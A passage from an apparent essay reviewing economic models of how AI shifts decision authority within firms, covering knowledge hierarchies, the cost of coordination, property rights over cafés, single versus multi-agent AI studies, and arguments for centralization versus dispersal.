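With the costs from one of the paper's illustrations and an error rate of 10%, workers can solve 41% of problems before AI. When AI does the easiest 40% of tasks, the firm hires workers who can solve 51%. When AI does 80%, it hires workers who can solve 80%. The share of problems that goes to experts falls from 59% to 49% and then to 20%. The span of control narrows from 3.4 workers per expert to 3.3 when AI does 40% of tasks, because the firm needs fewer workers but still needs most of its experts, and then widens to 5.8 when AI does 80%. If the AI becomes capable and reliable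 enough, the firm hires only workers who can solve everything, and the expert layer disappears.

AI that answers workers' questions in place of an expert has the opposite effect. A worker who has to ask a question can't check the answer, so an expert does. Suppose that consulting an expert takes 0.8 of a unit of her time, checking an answer takes 0.3, and the error rate is again 10%. Before AI, workers solve 65% of problems and experts handle the other 35%. Once the firm adopts an AI that can solve the easiest 60% of problems, it hires workers who can solve only 31%. Experts now answer 40% of problems themselves and check the AI's answers to another 29%, so they have a say in about twice as many problems as before.

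Improving this AI doesn't return decisions to the workers. If it can solve 90% of problems instead of 60%, the experts answer fewer questions and check more of the AI's answers, but the workers still solve 31% of problems alone. The firm chooses how much the workers know by comparing their wages with the cost of checking one more answer, and neither depends on how many problems the AI can solve.

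The model has two other cases, and the firm hires less knowledgeable workers in both. In one, AI lets a worker attempt a wider range of problems, but an expert has to check whatever lies beyond the worker's own knowledge. In the other, AI helps experts answer questions faster, which is much like a fall in *h*. In all four cases, spans first narrow and then widen as AI improves.

Xu and colleagues present these results as findings about skills and the shape of the firm. The results also bear on authority if the person who checks the AI's answer can reject it, because the AI then proposes a decision and that person approves it. Workers approve the AI's proposals when it does routine tasks, and experts approve them when it answers workers' questions.

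The weakest assumption is that checking always takes as much knowledge as solving. A programmer who couldn't write a piece of code can sometimes run a test that shows whether it works, and an operator can see whether the machine starts. Where checking is this easy, a worker could approve answers to problems he couldn't have solved, and fewer decisions would go to the experts. In the model, the firm also checks every output, however reliable the AI becomes. Xu and colleagues say the model fits best where answers are clearly right or wrong and errors are expensive, as in software, law and finance.

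### Cheaper supervision and its limits

AI could also leave the work to people and reduce the time a manager spends coordinating each of them. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) models this possibility. Farach, who works at Microsoft, divides a manager's time per worker into a routine part, which AI can reduce, and a part that it can't. The second part represents consequential decisions that the firm can't easily test before committing to them. In Farach's example, AI writes a newsroom's routine items, while an editor still decides whether to publish a disputed story.

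If *K* is the firm's stock of AI and *γ* measures how well it reduces routine coordination, the time per worker is

remainder + (starting time − remainder) / (1 + *γK*).

The number of workers a manager can supervise is 1 divided by the share of her time each worker takes. Suppose that share is 30% at first, so she can supervise 3.3 workers. If AI can reduce the share toward zero, enough AI lets her supervise any number of people. If AI cannot reduce it below 6%, she can never supervise more than 16.7. For a firm with 10,000 workers, the model's formula gives eight layers at the start and, with the 6% limit, never fewer than four.

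The long-run outcome thus depends heavily on whether the remainder is zero. The paper also describes four regimes, which depend on whether AI helps the most skilled managers more than others and whether cheaper coordination creates new tasks. In the "Winner Takes All" regime, for example, AI favours skilled managers and creates no new tasks, so the best managers' teams may grow much faster than the rest. Farach has corrected an earlier claim that a positive remainder would leave the regimes largely unchanged, and they now describe only the transition. If the remainder is positive and the same for every manager, managers' spans of control eventually become equal again.

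Farach assumes the size of the remainder rather than estimating it, and the model does not include a reason why some decisions stay with a manager. AI might be bad at them, or the firm might want a person to be accountable for them. In the second case, the remainder would partly measure how much authority the firm chooses to leave to its managers, and better AI would not remove it.

### Why the models disagree

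| | What AI does | What workers know | Checking AI's errors | Spans of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ide and Talamàs | Takes jobs as a worker or solver | Fixed, but people change jobs | No special cost | Depend on how much the AI knows |
| Xu and colleagues | Replaces or assists workers or experts | The firm chooses | A person checks every output | Narrow, then widen |
| Farach | Reduces a manager's time per worker | Does not affect spans | Not modelled separately | Widen, with a limit if some decisions need a manager |

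The models disagree about spans of control mainly because they treat workers' knowledge differently. In Xu and colleagues' model, when help takes less expert time, the firm can hire people who know less and ask more. Their extra questions can use up the time that AI saved, so spans may narrow. In Farach's model, supervising a worker takes the same time whatever the worker knows, so reducing that time can only widen the span. Bloom and colleagues' model allows either result, for the same reason as Xu and colleagues' model.

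The models agree more closely about how AI changes the human workforce. In Ide and Talamàs's model, basic AI takes over routine work and moves people up into problem-solving. In Xu and colleagues' model, AI that does routine work leads the firm to hire workers who know more. AI that supplies expertise has the reverse effect, turning some problem-solvers into workers in the first model and leading the firm to hire workers who know less in the second. This suggests that the job AI does matters more than how much AI a firm uses. But both models build on Garicano's theory, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

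### Who controls the answers

No one in these models can change the AI's recommendations to suit their own aims. In Ide and Talamàs's model, every firm has access to the same AI and rents computing power at the market price. The 2024 version explicitly leaves out the AI's developers and the owners of the computing power. Xu and colleagues' main model treats the AI's abilities as given and leaves out licence fees, while Farach gives the firm a stock of AI without specifying who set it up.

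This omission does little harm when a problem has one right answer that everyone wants. If a machine has stopped because of a blown fuse, it hardly matters who configured the system that diagnosed the fault. The omission matters more when the best answer depends on whose aims it serves. An operator may prefer a repair that keeps his machine running until the end of the shift, while headquarters may prefer a replacement that lowers costs over the year. Whoever sets the AI's instructions can then influence every decision in which people follow its advice.

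Ide and Talamàs defend the assumption of a single AI by pointing to competition. Computing power can run any model, so if several AIs need similar amounts of it, firms will use only the most advanced. They cite a survey in which most companies had made it easy to switch between models. Unequal access to AI could weaken this argument. Even if the argument holds, competition protects the company that buys the AI and not necessarily the employee who uses it, because the employee can't switch to another system if the employer chose this one.

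Suppose two companies rent the same AI and their workers ask it questions equally often. In one, each plant writes its own instructions for the AI, while in the other, headquarters writes them for all the plants. The two companies would be identical in the three models, although the second is more centralized. In Garicano's theory, people at the top can make only a limited number of decisions because expert time is scarce, but headquarters in the second company can influence thousands of decisions a day without anyone there reading the workers' questions.

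## The case that AI moves decisions to headquarters

When headquarters writes the AI's instructions for all its plants, it usually has the power to do so because it owns them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask whether a business does better when headquarters or local managers own its assets, and argue that powerful enough AI will shift the advantage towards headquarters. Their argument is mainly a forecast, because it concerns "transformative" AI, which could do all the cognitive work that people do.

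### Why owners invest more

The argument uses the property-rights theory of the firm, which the economists Grossman, Hart and Moore developed in papers published in 1986 and 1990. A contract cannot cover every situation, and the owner of an asset has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. The owner can also take the asset away if negotiations fail.

Suppose a café manager spends months learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. No contract can specify this work in advance, so he and the company bargain over the profit afterwards. If the bargaining fails and he owns the shop and the ovens, he can run the café alone and still earn something from what he has learned. If the company owns them, he leaves with nothing. He will do more of this work when he has a better fallback, because he can expect to keep more of the benefit. The same is true of headquarters when it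 invests in the business.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's basic model has one headquarters and two managers, each with a café. The three parties divide the profit by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds to the business across all the orders in which they could join. There are six such orders. A manager joins last in two of them, completing the full business. In one, he joins headquarters before the other manager arrives. In the other three, he arrives before headquarters and can only work alone, because the model does not let the managers form a business without headquarters. His reward for extra effort is therefore one third of what the effort adds to the full business, one sixth of what it adds to a business of himself and headquarters, and half of what it adds when he works alone.

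Who should own the cafés depends on two quantities. The first, the coordination gain *λ*, is the factor by which the value of extra effort rises when both cafés operate together instead of one. If *λ* is 1, coordination adds nothing. The second, *α*, compares the value of a manager's extra effort when he runs his café alone with its value when he runs it with headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call *α* "local autonomy", but it measures how well he could do without headquarters, not how many decisions he makes.

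### When headquarters should own the cafés

Suppose that an extra hour of the manager's effort adds $60 to what he and headquarters can earn from his café. The same hour adds $12 if he works alone (*α* = 0.2) and $90 if headquarters brings both cafés to the bargain (*λ* = 1.5). He gets a third of what he adds to the full business whoever owns the cafés, so that share does not affect the comparison.

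If headquarters owns both cafés, he gets a sixth of $90, or $15, and has no fallback. If he owns his café, he gets a sixth of $60 plus half of $12, or $16, so he has slightly more reason to work hard as an owner. If *λ* were 1.7, central ownership would give him $17, and he would have more reason to work hard under headquarters.

In general, central ownership gives managers the stronger motive if *λ*/6 is greater than 1/6 + *α*/2. Multiplying by six gives

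*λ* > 1 + 3*α*,

which is 1.6 in this example. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns both cafés, because its own fallback is better. Everyone tends to invest too little, since each party pays the full cost of its effort and receives only part of the benefit. When the condition holds, central ownership reduces this problem for managers and headquarters alike, so total profit rises.

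The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With *λ* = 1.5, the managers would work less under central ownership, but the extra effort from headquarters might more than make up for this.

The threshold also depends on the assumption that the managers cannot work together without headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that a hub reduces the communication needed, since ten cafés need only ten links to headquarters but ninety if each has a link to every other. AI could make those ninety links easy to maintain as well. If the two managers could obtain the same coordination gain on their own, and profit were divided in the same way, the threshold would rise to (1 + 2*α*)/(1 − *α*). That is an increase from 1.6 to 1.75 when *α* is 0.2, and from 2.5 to 4 when *α* is 0.5. The case for central ownership is therefore much weaker where local units can do well alone and can coordinate with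 each other directly.

### When knowledge cannot leave the manager

Now suppose that each café is useless without its manager's local knowledge, which he cannot pass on. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, when it bargains with one manager, the other café is worth nothing without the other manager. The extra hour then adds $60 to their joint business, not $90. The manager gets $10 if headquarters owns his café and still gets $16 if he owns it himself.

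Headquarters has the same motive to invest in both cases, because it can't run any café alone. Local ownership is therefore better, however large *λ* is. The three parties still benefit from coordination when they all work together, whoever owns the cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this result as a formal version of Hayek's argument.

AI changes the result if it makes the manager's knowledge alienable, so that someone else can hold it. The paper predicts that AI will do this by digitizing records, learning skills from the traces experts leave in their work, and finding patterns that no person knew. Headquarters could then own both the café and the knowledge needed to run it, and the condition *λ* > 1 + 3*α* would apply again.

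Central ownership can be better once knowledge is alienable, but it isn't always. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig presented a simpler model at a workshop in September 2025, with one entrepreneur and one headquarters. In that model, either could be the better owner once knowledge can move, depending on whose investment matters more. They also acknowledge that AI could pass headquarters' knowledge to the managers, which might make local ownership feasible where it was not before. The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on their chapter, agrees that AI might centralize power by transferring tacit knowledge.

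### How much headquarters can take in

Even if every manager's knowledge could travel, headquarters might be unable to absorb it all. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to *N* managers and let headquarters process only *K* of their cafés. A manager's share of what he adds together with headquarters alone becomes (*N* − 1)/[2(*N* + 1)] in their formula. The weight on his fallback is still one half, because he arrives before headquarters in half of all possible orders. Assuming that the cafés are alike and adding up the managers' incentives, central ownership wins if

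*λ* > (*N*/*K*)(1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

If there are two cafés and headquarters can process both, the threshold is again 1 + 3*α*. This condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so headquarters might be the better owner even below the threshold.

AI raises *K* by letting headquarters search more records, read more of them at once and work through them faster. The table shows the effect for ten cafés with *α* = 0.2, with one assumption changed in the last column.

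| Cafés headquarters can process (*K*) | Threshold for *λ* in the formula | Threshold if other cafés keep their ordinary value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.44 | 3.44 |
| 2 | 6.22 | 2.22 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 1.49 |
| 8 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

In the original formula, raising *K* from five to ten halves the threshold. A coordination gain of 1.5 would be far too small to meet the condition before the change and more than enough afterwards.

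The formula probably overstates this effect. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that cafés that headquarters cannot process miss out on the coordination gain, but their equations also give the managers of those cafés no reward from working with headquarters alone. If such a café kept its ordinary value, as if *λ* were 1, the threshold at *K* = 5 would be 1.49, so a gain of 1.5 would be just enough even before AI improved. More processing capacity would still favour headquarters, but by much less.

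### What the manager loses

*K* describes how much headquarters can absorb, and alienability describes whether it can get the knowledge at all. An earlier example isolates alienability and shows who gains from it. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) describes a wholesaler who makes a product and a retailer who knows the local customers. Revenue is the square root of the product of their efforts, and each party's cost is half the square of its own effort.

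While the wholesaler and the retailer each have essential knowledge, they split the revenue equally. Each makes an effort of 1/4, and they share a surplus of 3/16. If sensors and predictive software then give the wholesaler all the retailer's knowledge, she can pay him just enough to cover the cost of his work and keep the rest. Both efforts rise to 1/2 and the total surplus rises to 1/4. The retailer is still paid 1/8 but makes twice the effort, so his share of the surplus falls from 3/32 to nothing.

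The wholesaler gains enough to compensate him and still be better off, but she does not need to if she can get his knowledge from sales data without his consent. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, by contrast, the parties agree on who will own the assets, so they choose the ownership arrangement that maximizes their combined gain.

The 2018 example also assumes that the wholesaler can specify the retailer's effort in a contract once she has his knowledge. But she can know what customers want without knowing whether he serves them well. If she still can't observe his effort, taking away his share of the profit could make him work less. Part of the gain in the example therefore comes from better monitoring, which the later model leaves out.

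### From ownership to decisions

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict that local managers will lose autonomy, but their three conditions concern who owns the assets. A chain that owns all its cafés may let each manager choose the menu, while a manager who owns his café may have a franchise contract that prescribes every recipe. Ownership gives headquarters the right to make the decisions that contracts leave open, but headquarters may still leave them to a manager. Centralized ownership could plausibly lead to centralized decisions, since an owner who has the manager's knowledge has less reason to delegate, but this needs a separate argument. One possible limit is that, in Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager whose superior often overrules him has less reason to find things out.

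Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim (2019), in *Strategic Automation and Decision-making Authority*, model who makes a decision while keeping ownership fixed. Their example is a car company with an established petrol division and a new electric one. An executive has to decide how far to favour electric cars, for example in the research budget. Only the manager of the electric division knows how much the market has changed, but he cares more about his own division than the other. The executive must therefore either decide without that information or let him make a biased decision.

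The company can also automate some of its production. An automated task yields the same profit however well the division is doing, so a division with more automation depends less on the executive's decision. If the executive keeps the decision, she automates the electric division so that the company loses less money from her ignorance. If she delegates it, she automates the petrol division to protect it from the manager's bias.

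Let *w* be the weight the manager gives to the petrol division's profit when his own division's has a weight of 1, and let *ζ* be the share of one division's tasks that the company can automate. The executive should keep the decision if

*ζ* ≥ 3 − 1/*w*.

She should always make the decision herself if *w* is below one third and always delegate it if *w* is above one half, so automation matters only between those values. With *w* = 0.4, for instance, she should delegate until the company can automate half of a division, then take the decision back. The manager loses authority even though his own job hasn't been automated. If he can send her reports that she can't verify, she keeps the decision over a wider range of *w*, but more automation makes his reports less informative.

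In this model, headquarters centralizes because it needs the manager's knowledge less, whereas in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument it acquires that knowledge. But by the time central control is better, the decision is less important and it hardly matters who makes it. With *w* = 0.4 and no automation, imperfect decisions lose an expected 20.8% of the extra profit a division makes in good conditions if the executive decides, and 19.7% if the manager does. With 80% automation, the expected loss is 5.8% if the executive decides and 5.9% if the manager does.

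The model also fits machines that stabilize production better than it fits AI that gathers information. AI that gave the executive the manager's information would directly remove the manager's main advantage, even if the company automated nothing.

### Delay, surprises and law

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several reasons some decisions would stay local even with very capable AI, including communication delays and failed links. A vehicle on Mars must often act on its own because a signal from Earth can take more than 20 minutes to reach it. Trading systems and military drones may have to react within milliseconds. But such cases are unusual, and a decision like a café's milk order can easily wait for a reply from headquarters.

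Unforeseen events could keep more decisions local. No contract or set of instructions can anticipate everything, and interacting AI systems may create new situations faster than anyone can write rules for them. Someone then needs the right to act without instructions, and it may have to be whoever is on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local decisions may be better in turbulent periods, but expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as communication and AI improve. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues' finding about firms in the Great Recession fits the view that turbulence favors local decisions. A small share of decisions could still include many of the most important ones, since emergencies are rare but serious.

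Laws can also limit centralization. Merger control restricts what a company may own, but the company can still run everything it already owns from headquarters. Privacy rules may stop headquarters from collecting the local data it would need to make decisions. A licensing rule that reserves a decision for a doctor or a pilot directly protects that person's formal authority, although that person may still follow the AI's advice every time.

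### Would AI agents delegate to each other?

Headquarters could run a separate AI agent, a system that plans and acts towards a goal, for each café. If a group of agents with different local information made better decisions than one central agent, even a fully automated company might disperse its decisions. In 2025 Brynjolfsson and Hitzig answered this objection with studies in which a single agent often did at least as well as a group. Later work suggests that whether a group does better depends on the task.

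*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group in 260 configurations, using the same tools, instructions and computing budgets. In financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, agents under a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. In a planning task where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse. Agents that exchanged messages as equals had a small advantage of 9.2% in searching the web.

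By the study's measure, agents that worked independently, with nobody checking their errors, amplified those errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for groups with a central coordinator. So the best case for dividing up the work also had a central agent that reviewed it.

Groups of AI agents often look better than they are because they use more computing. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and five kinds of group the same reasoning budget on questions that required linking several facts. The single agents did as well or better, except when they could no longer make good use of the material they were given.

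Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found a similar pattern. Groups of models were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than single models that could answer several times or use a comparable budget. In one set of 14 comparisons, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote among five answers without debate 74.7%.

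*PACE* also includes a proof that agents with the same evidence cannot add information about the answer by exchanging messages, although the extra reasoning may still be useful. Communication can add information only if the agents hold different evidence, which is the situation Hayek described. Most debates among identical agents are therefore a poor test of whether each café should have its own agent.

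Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested agents with different evidence, using a single openly available model. The agents' debate beat an alternative that used less computation and no communication, but it did worse than a control in which the messages had the wrong content, and worse than guessing among the four answers. Together the agents had the information, but they failed to combine it. A more capable model might succeed, so the result isn't conclusive.

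Long tasks give another reason to divide work among agents. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models a trade-off between the errors a single agent makes as its task gets longer and the errors that arise when one agent hands work to another. In the model, dividing the work produces fewer errors once the task is long enough.

In September 2026, OpenAI divided work among agents on a very large scale to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company's account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the agents reached the solution in about 88 hours after sending 2.7 million messages and producing approximately 130 billion tokens, or fragments of text. This shows that large groups of agents can do exceptional work, which makes a general preference for single agents hard to defend, but not that a group was better than the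 same amount of computing used in some other way.

A company can divide work among AI agents without dispersing authority among people. OpenAI's agents made choices as they worked, but OpenAI chose the problems and launched the agents. A café company could likewise run a thousand local agents under one set of instructions. If the agents followed those instructions reliably, headquarters could delegate to them without the conflicts of interest that make delegating to managers costly. An all-AI company might then make most of its decisions locally without giving any local person authority.

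### From the firm to the whole economy

An AI that can coordinate a thousand cafés may still be unable to coordinate an economy. In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu doubted that AI could replace markets, an idea he called "AI socialism". He argued that people in markets create new information as they adapt to change, in addition to using what already exists, so no planner could have all of it in advance.

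Acemoglu's other objection would hold even if AI could do all the calculations. He argued that a lack of information did not cause the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Stalin knew enough, and used what he knew to extract as much grain as possible. A central authority with the wrong aims can use better information to make decisions that are worse for everyone else.

That is a stronger challenge to the claim that centralization would be beneficial than to the prediction that it will happen. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig judge each arrangement by its total surplus. Their model, like the knowledge-hierarchy model, leaves out people who want control for its own sake and might centralize decisions even where coordination brought little gain.

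Acemoglu also questioned whether markets would keep information dispersed. Google and Microsoft were then leading AI development, and he thought much of humanity might end up getting its information from the same model. Shops and cafés could remain independent but all rely on one company's answers. People have long used Hayek's argument to oppose regulation, but Acemoglu concluded that preserving the dispersal Hayek valued might now require more regulation.

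## The case that AI moves decisions to individuals and small firms

Headquarters staff at a café chain know how to do things that café managers don't, such as plan an advertising campaign or run a supply chain. Much of this knowledge is tacit too, and Goldfarb points out that AI could pass it to the managers. A franchise company has already written many local decisions into a manual, so most of the knowledge that only AI can make transferable may be at headquarters. With that knowledge, the owner of one restaurant could forecast demand, manage stock and analyse customers as a large company does, and might no longer need the franchise company.

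Goldfarb gives two more reasons to expect dispersal. One person with AI may be able to do work that used to take a whole department, and AI may spread so fast that a great many people have it.

### Whose knowledge travels

AI can either concentrate or disperse decision authority under the property-rights model, in which owning an asset gives a party a better fallback if bargaining fails. In an invented example, running a café requires the premises, the manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood, and headquarters' knowledge of marketing and supply. An extra hour of effort by either the manager or headquarters adds $60 to the café's earnings if they work together, and $40 if the one who made the effort can run the café without the other. With two parties, the Shapley value gives each of them half of what their effort adds when they work together plus half of what it adds when they work alone.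 The example also assumes that AI copies only what the parties already know, so anything they learn later stays with them.

Before AI, neither headquarters nor the manager can run the café alone, so each gets $30 for the extra hour, whoever owns the premises. If AI gives headquarters the manager's knowledge, headquarters can run the café alone as long as it owns the premises, and its reward rises to $50. The manager would gain nothing from owning the premises, because he still lacks headquarters' knowledge. If AI instead gives the manager headquarters' knowledge, the positions are reversed.

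| Knowledge that AI copies | Headquarters' reward if it owns the café | Manager's reward if he owns the café | Better owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 | $30 | No difference |
| The manager's | $50 | $30 | Headquarters |
| Headquarters' | $30 | $50 | Manager |
| Both | $50 | $50 | Whoever's effort matters more |

The party that doesn't own the café gets $30 in every case. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig focus on AI that copies the manager's knowledge, while Goldfarb focuses on AI that copies headquarters' knowledge. The model can't be used to predict which of the two AI will do more.

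Headquarters would be unlikely to share its knowledge with a franchisee who might leave, but he might get much the same skills without its consent from a general AI system that learned marketing and stock control elsewhere. He would still lose the right to use the chain's name if he left.

### When coordination still favours headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that even in the reverse case, where headquarters' knowledge reaches the managers, central ownership remains better if the cafés depend heavily on each other. The example above has only one café, so it leaves out this dependence. In their model with two cafés, central ownership is better if *λ* > 1 + 3*α*, where *λ* is the gain from coordination and *α* measures how well a manager could do without headquarters.

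But giving managers headquarters' knowledge should raise *α*, since a manager who can do his own forecasting and marketing will earn more alone. If *α* rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the threshold for *λ* rises from 1.6 to 2.8. If the managers can also coordinate with each other directly, the threshold rises to 5.5. When the coordination gain is below the threshold, it is no longer guaranteed that headquarters should own the cafés, though this doesn't prove that the managers should.

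The answer therefore holds best where headquarters mainly controls many units jointly, rather than supplying skills that one unit could use by itself. In an airline, for example, holding one flight for late passengers may delay three others, so a local manager couldn't run his part of the network alone even with excellent forecasts. The answer is weaker for cafés that share little more than a name and a menu.

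Goldfarb agrees that decisions depend on each other. An article he wrote with the economists Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2022), makes this point about decisions in different parts of an organization. The disagreement is about who can coordinate decisions. Goldfarb thinks AI could also make coordination easier for networks of small, independent firms.

### What one person can do with AI

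Goldfarb cites an experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble to support the claim that one person could replace a group. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell’Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) analysed the work of 791 of the company's professionals, who each spent a day in mid-2024 on a real problem from their own part of the business, such as baby care or grooming. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants came up with five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Expert evaluators scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

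Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher (about 6%), individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher (both about 10%). One person with AI thus did about as well as two people without it. AI also helped people work outside their specialty. Among people working alone without AI, researchers proposed more technical ideas than commercial staff, but this difference disappeared with AI. People who seldom worked on new products did about as well alone with AI as pairs that included someone who regularly worked on them.

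This is good evidence that AI can replace some of a colleague's help on a short, well-defined task. It may understate what AI can do now, since GPT-4 is an old model and the participants had little practice with such tools. But the pairs were mostly strangers who met online for a day, so the result may not apply to established teams or whole departments. Pairs with AI were the only group that clearly produced more of the very best proposals. About 15% of theirs ranked in the top tenth, compared with about 6% from individuals without AI, so a company that wants exceptional ideas still has a reason to keep teams.

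The experiment shows much less about authority. The company supplied the problems, and the participants knew the best proposals would go to the leaders of their business units. In the experiment, they could propose ideas but not approve them. A company whose employees need less help from colleagues might give each of them more freedom. It might also employ fewer people and let the same leaders choose among their proposals.

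People who use AI to develop ideas may have reason to let someone else choose among them. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that participants with AI picked the best of their own five ideas about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The ideas that participants with AI picked were still better on average, because AI had improved all five.

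Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted a one-person company worth a billion dollars, which would be the extreme case of AI letting one person do the work of many. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see this prediction as a sign of centralization, while Goldfarb replies that it could equally mean radical decentralization. Inside such a company, the founder makes every decision. Across the economy, decisions would become more dispersed if thousands of these companies replaced a few large ones, and more concentrated if a few of them replaced thousands of ordinary businesses.

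### Who should decide when prediction is cheap

Choosing which idea to pursue takes judgment, which Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb distinguish from prediction in *Prediction Machines* (2018). To decide whether to carry an umbrella, you need to know the chance of rain, but also how much you like staying dry and how much you hate carrying an umbrella. Better predictions therefore make judgment more valuable.

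Suppose AI predicts a 30% chance of a busy lunchtime at the café. An extra tray of sandwiches costs $40, brings in $100 if lunchtime is busy and is wasted otherwise. It brings in $30 on average, so it isn't worth making. But if turning people away on a busy day would also cost the café $60 in future business, the tray is worth $48 on average and the café should make it. The forecast is the same in both cases, but the decision depends on how much future business the café would lose by disappointing customers.

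*From prediction to transformation* (2022), an article by three economists in the *Harvard Business Review*, concludes that when predictions become very accurate, decision rights will move to wherever judgment is still needed. A shop manager in a chain might decide how many sandwiches to make because he is best at guessing the number of customers. AI removes that advantage, but he should keep the decision if he also knows best how much harm it does to disappoint his regulars. If the main concern is the whole chain's reputation, headquarters may have the better judgment. Accurate predictions can therefore shift decisions toward local managers or toward headquarters.

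AI can also create decisions that nobody made before. The economists' 2022 book, *Power and Prediction*, argues that AI will make it necessary to replace catch-all rules with customized decisions, according to *Harnessing the predictive powers of AI*, an article in The European. If a franchise manual requires every café to make 60 sandwiches a day, for example, the manager has nothing to decide. With a good daily forecast, the best number changes every day, and the chain has to let someone choose it.

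Headquarters could avoid giving anyone that choice by putting its judgment into the software beforehand, for example by setting the AI to count each lost customer as a $6 loss. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (2019), also by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, finds that in complex environments, how better prediction affects the importance of judgment depends heavily on whether the improvement allows decisions to be automated.

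*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025) explains what a firm loses by fixing judgment in advance. The paper separates "payoff judgment", knowing what to do in a given situation, from "opportunity judgment", noticing that something could be improved. In the model, a worker keeps improving a product until he fails to notice another opportunity. If he has an 80% chance of noticing one each time, he finds four on average. An automated system nine tenths as good at noticing them has a 72% chance each time and finds about 2.6. To compensate, each of its improvements must be worth about 56% more than his, after costs.

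The paper concludes that better AI tools can make full automation less attractive, because they make a person's judgment more productive. But this assumes that the machine's own judgment stays the same while the tool improves. The same economists wrote in 2018 that only humans provide judgment, whereas their 2025 model allows generative AI to supply some of both kinds of judgment. If AI's judgment also improves, this reason for leaving decisions to people becomes weaker.

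Agrawal and colleagues also ask who should control the work in a team where one person is better at spotting opportunities and another at judging their value. In a hypothetical newsroom, a reporter finds stories, an editor knows which ones matter, and each conversation between them costs $10 of their time. The reporter has to tell the editor about every idea if she controls the work, but only about the ones that succeed if he does. His control saves an average of $5 per idea when half of them succeed, but only 50 cents when a better tool raises the success rate to 95%. Controlling the work also gives him less reason to work hard, because each success leads to a costly conversation.

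Better tools also narrow differences in technical skill, so control may shift to people with better judgment. In journalism, early desktop publishing shifted control from typesetters to editors. Software later became so simple that individual writers now often control the whole process. Agrawal and colleagues don't claim that control always moves down in this way, and in the one example they solve in full, better tools don't change who should have control.

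### Sellers on a platform

Many small firms already get the services of a headquarters without belonging to a chain. Shopify provides software for running an online shop, and Amazon's marketplace lets outside businesses sell on Amazon's site. Goldfarb notes that such platforms give millions of small sellers advanced tools for logistics, payments and analytics, while the sellers still make the business decisions. He also cites research by Stroube and Dushnitsky suggesting that Shopify has raised rates of entrepreneurship among historically underrepresented groups.

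A seller can decide what to stock and when to launch a product, but the platform sets the fees and the conditions for staying on it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that a hub has more power to enforce its terms than any one member of its network. A member can withhold only its own assets, while the hub can cut that member off from everyone else. A seller may therefore accept a rule that hurts his business because leaving the platform would hurt it more. This pressure is probably weaker for a seller who could move his own website and customer list to other software than for one whose customers all come through a marketplace.

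Whether selling on a platform disperses decisions also depends on what the seller did before. When a shop assistant leaves a chain to open an online shop, decisions about stock and prices move to her from a manager or headquarters, which is dispersal, though incomplete. An independent shopkeeper who moves his business to a marketplace already made those decisions, and may now have to follow the marketplace's rules on returns and delivery. That would reduce his decision authority, though it isn't strictly centralization, because he doesn't belong to the platform's organization.

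AI could increase the platform's influence even if the platform's rules stay the same. If the platform's AI recommends a price for every product and most sellers accept it without checking, those sellers keep the formal authority to set prices but give up much of the real authority.

### Wide access and its risks

Goldfarb's case depends on many people having access to powerful AI. He expects it to spread as personal computers and the internet did, especially if several developers compete and regulators allow open models. He says Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason to expect otherwise. But wide access would give headquarters the same AI as its franchisees. Each side could then learn what the other knows, and in the café example, the better owner of the café would be the side whose effort matters more.

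Not everyone with access to AI can use it well. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study by Otis and co-authors of small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya, in which AI advice did not help the weakest performers. Wide access may therefore do more to strengthen small firms run by people with good judgment than to help people who lack it start new firms.

Goldfarb also warns that dispersal would not necessarily make people better off. AI that tailors information to each person could leave society more fragmented and polarized. The same tools that let one person do a department's work could help someone launch cyberattacks, spread misinformation or develop advanced weapons. The more harm one person can do with AI, the more reason governments and developers have to restrict access, which could limit dispersal.

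## What earlier information technology did to decisions in firms

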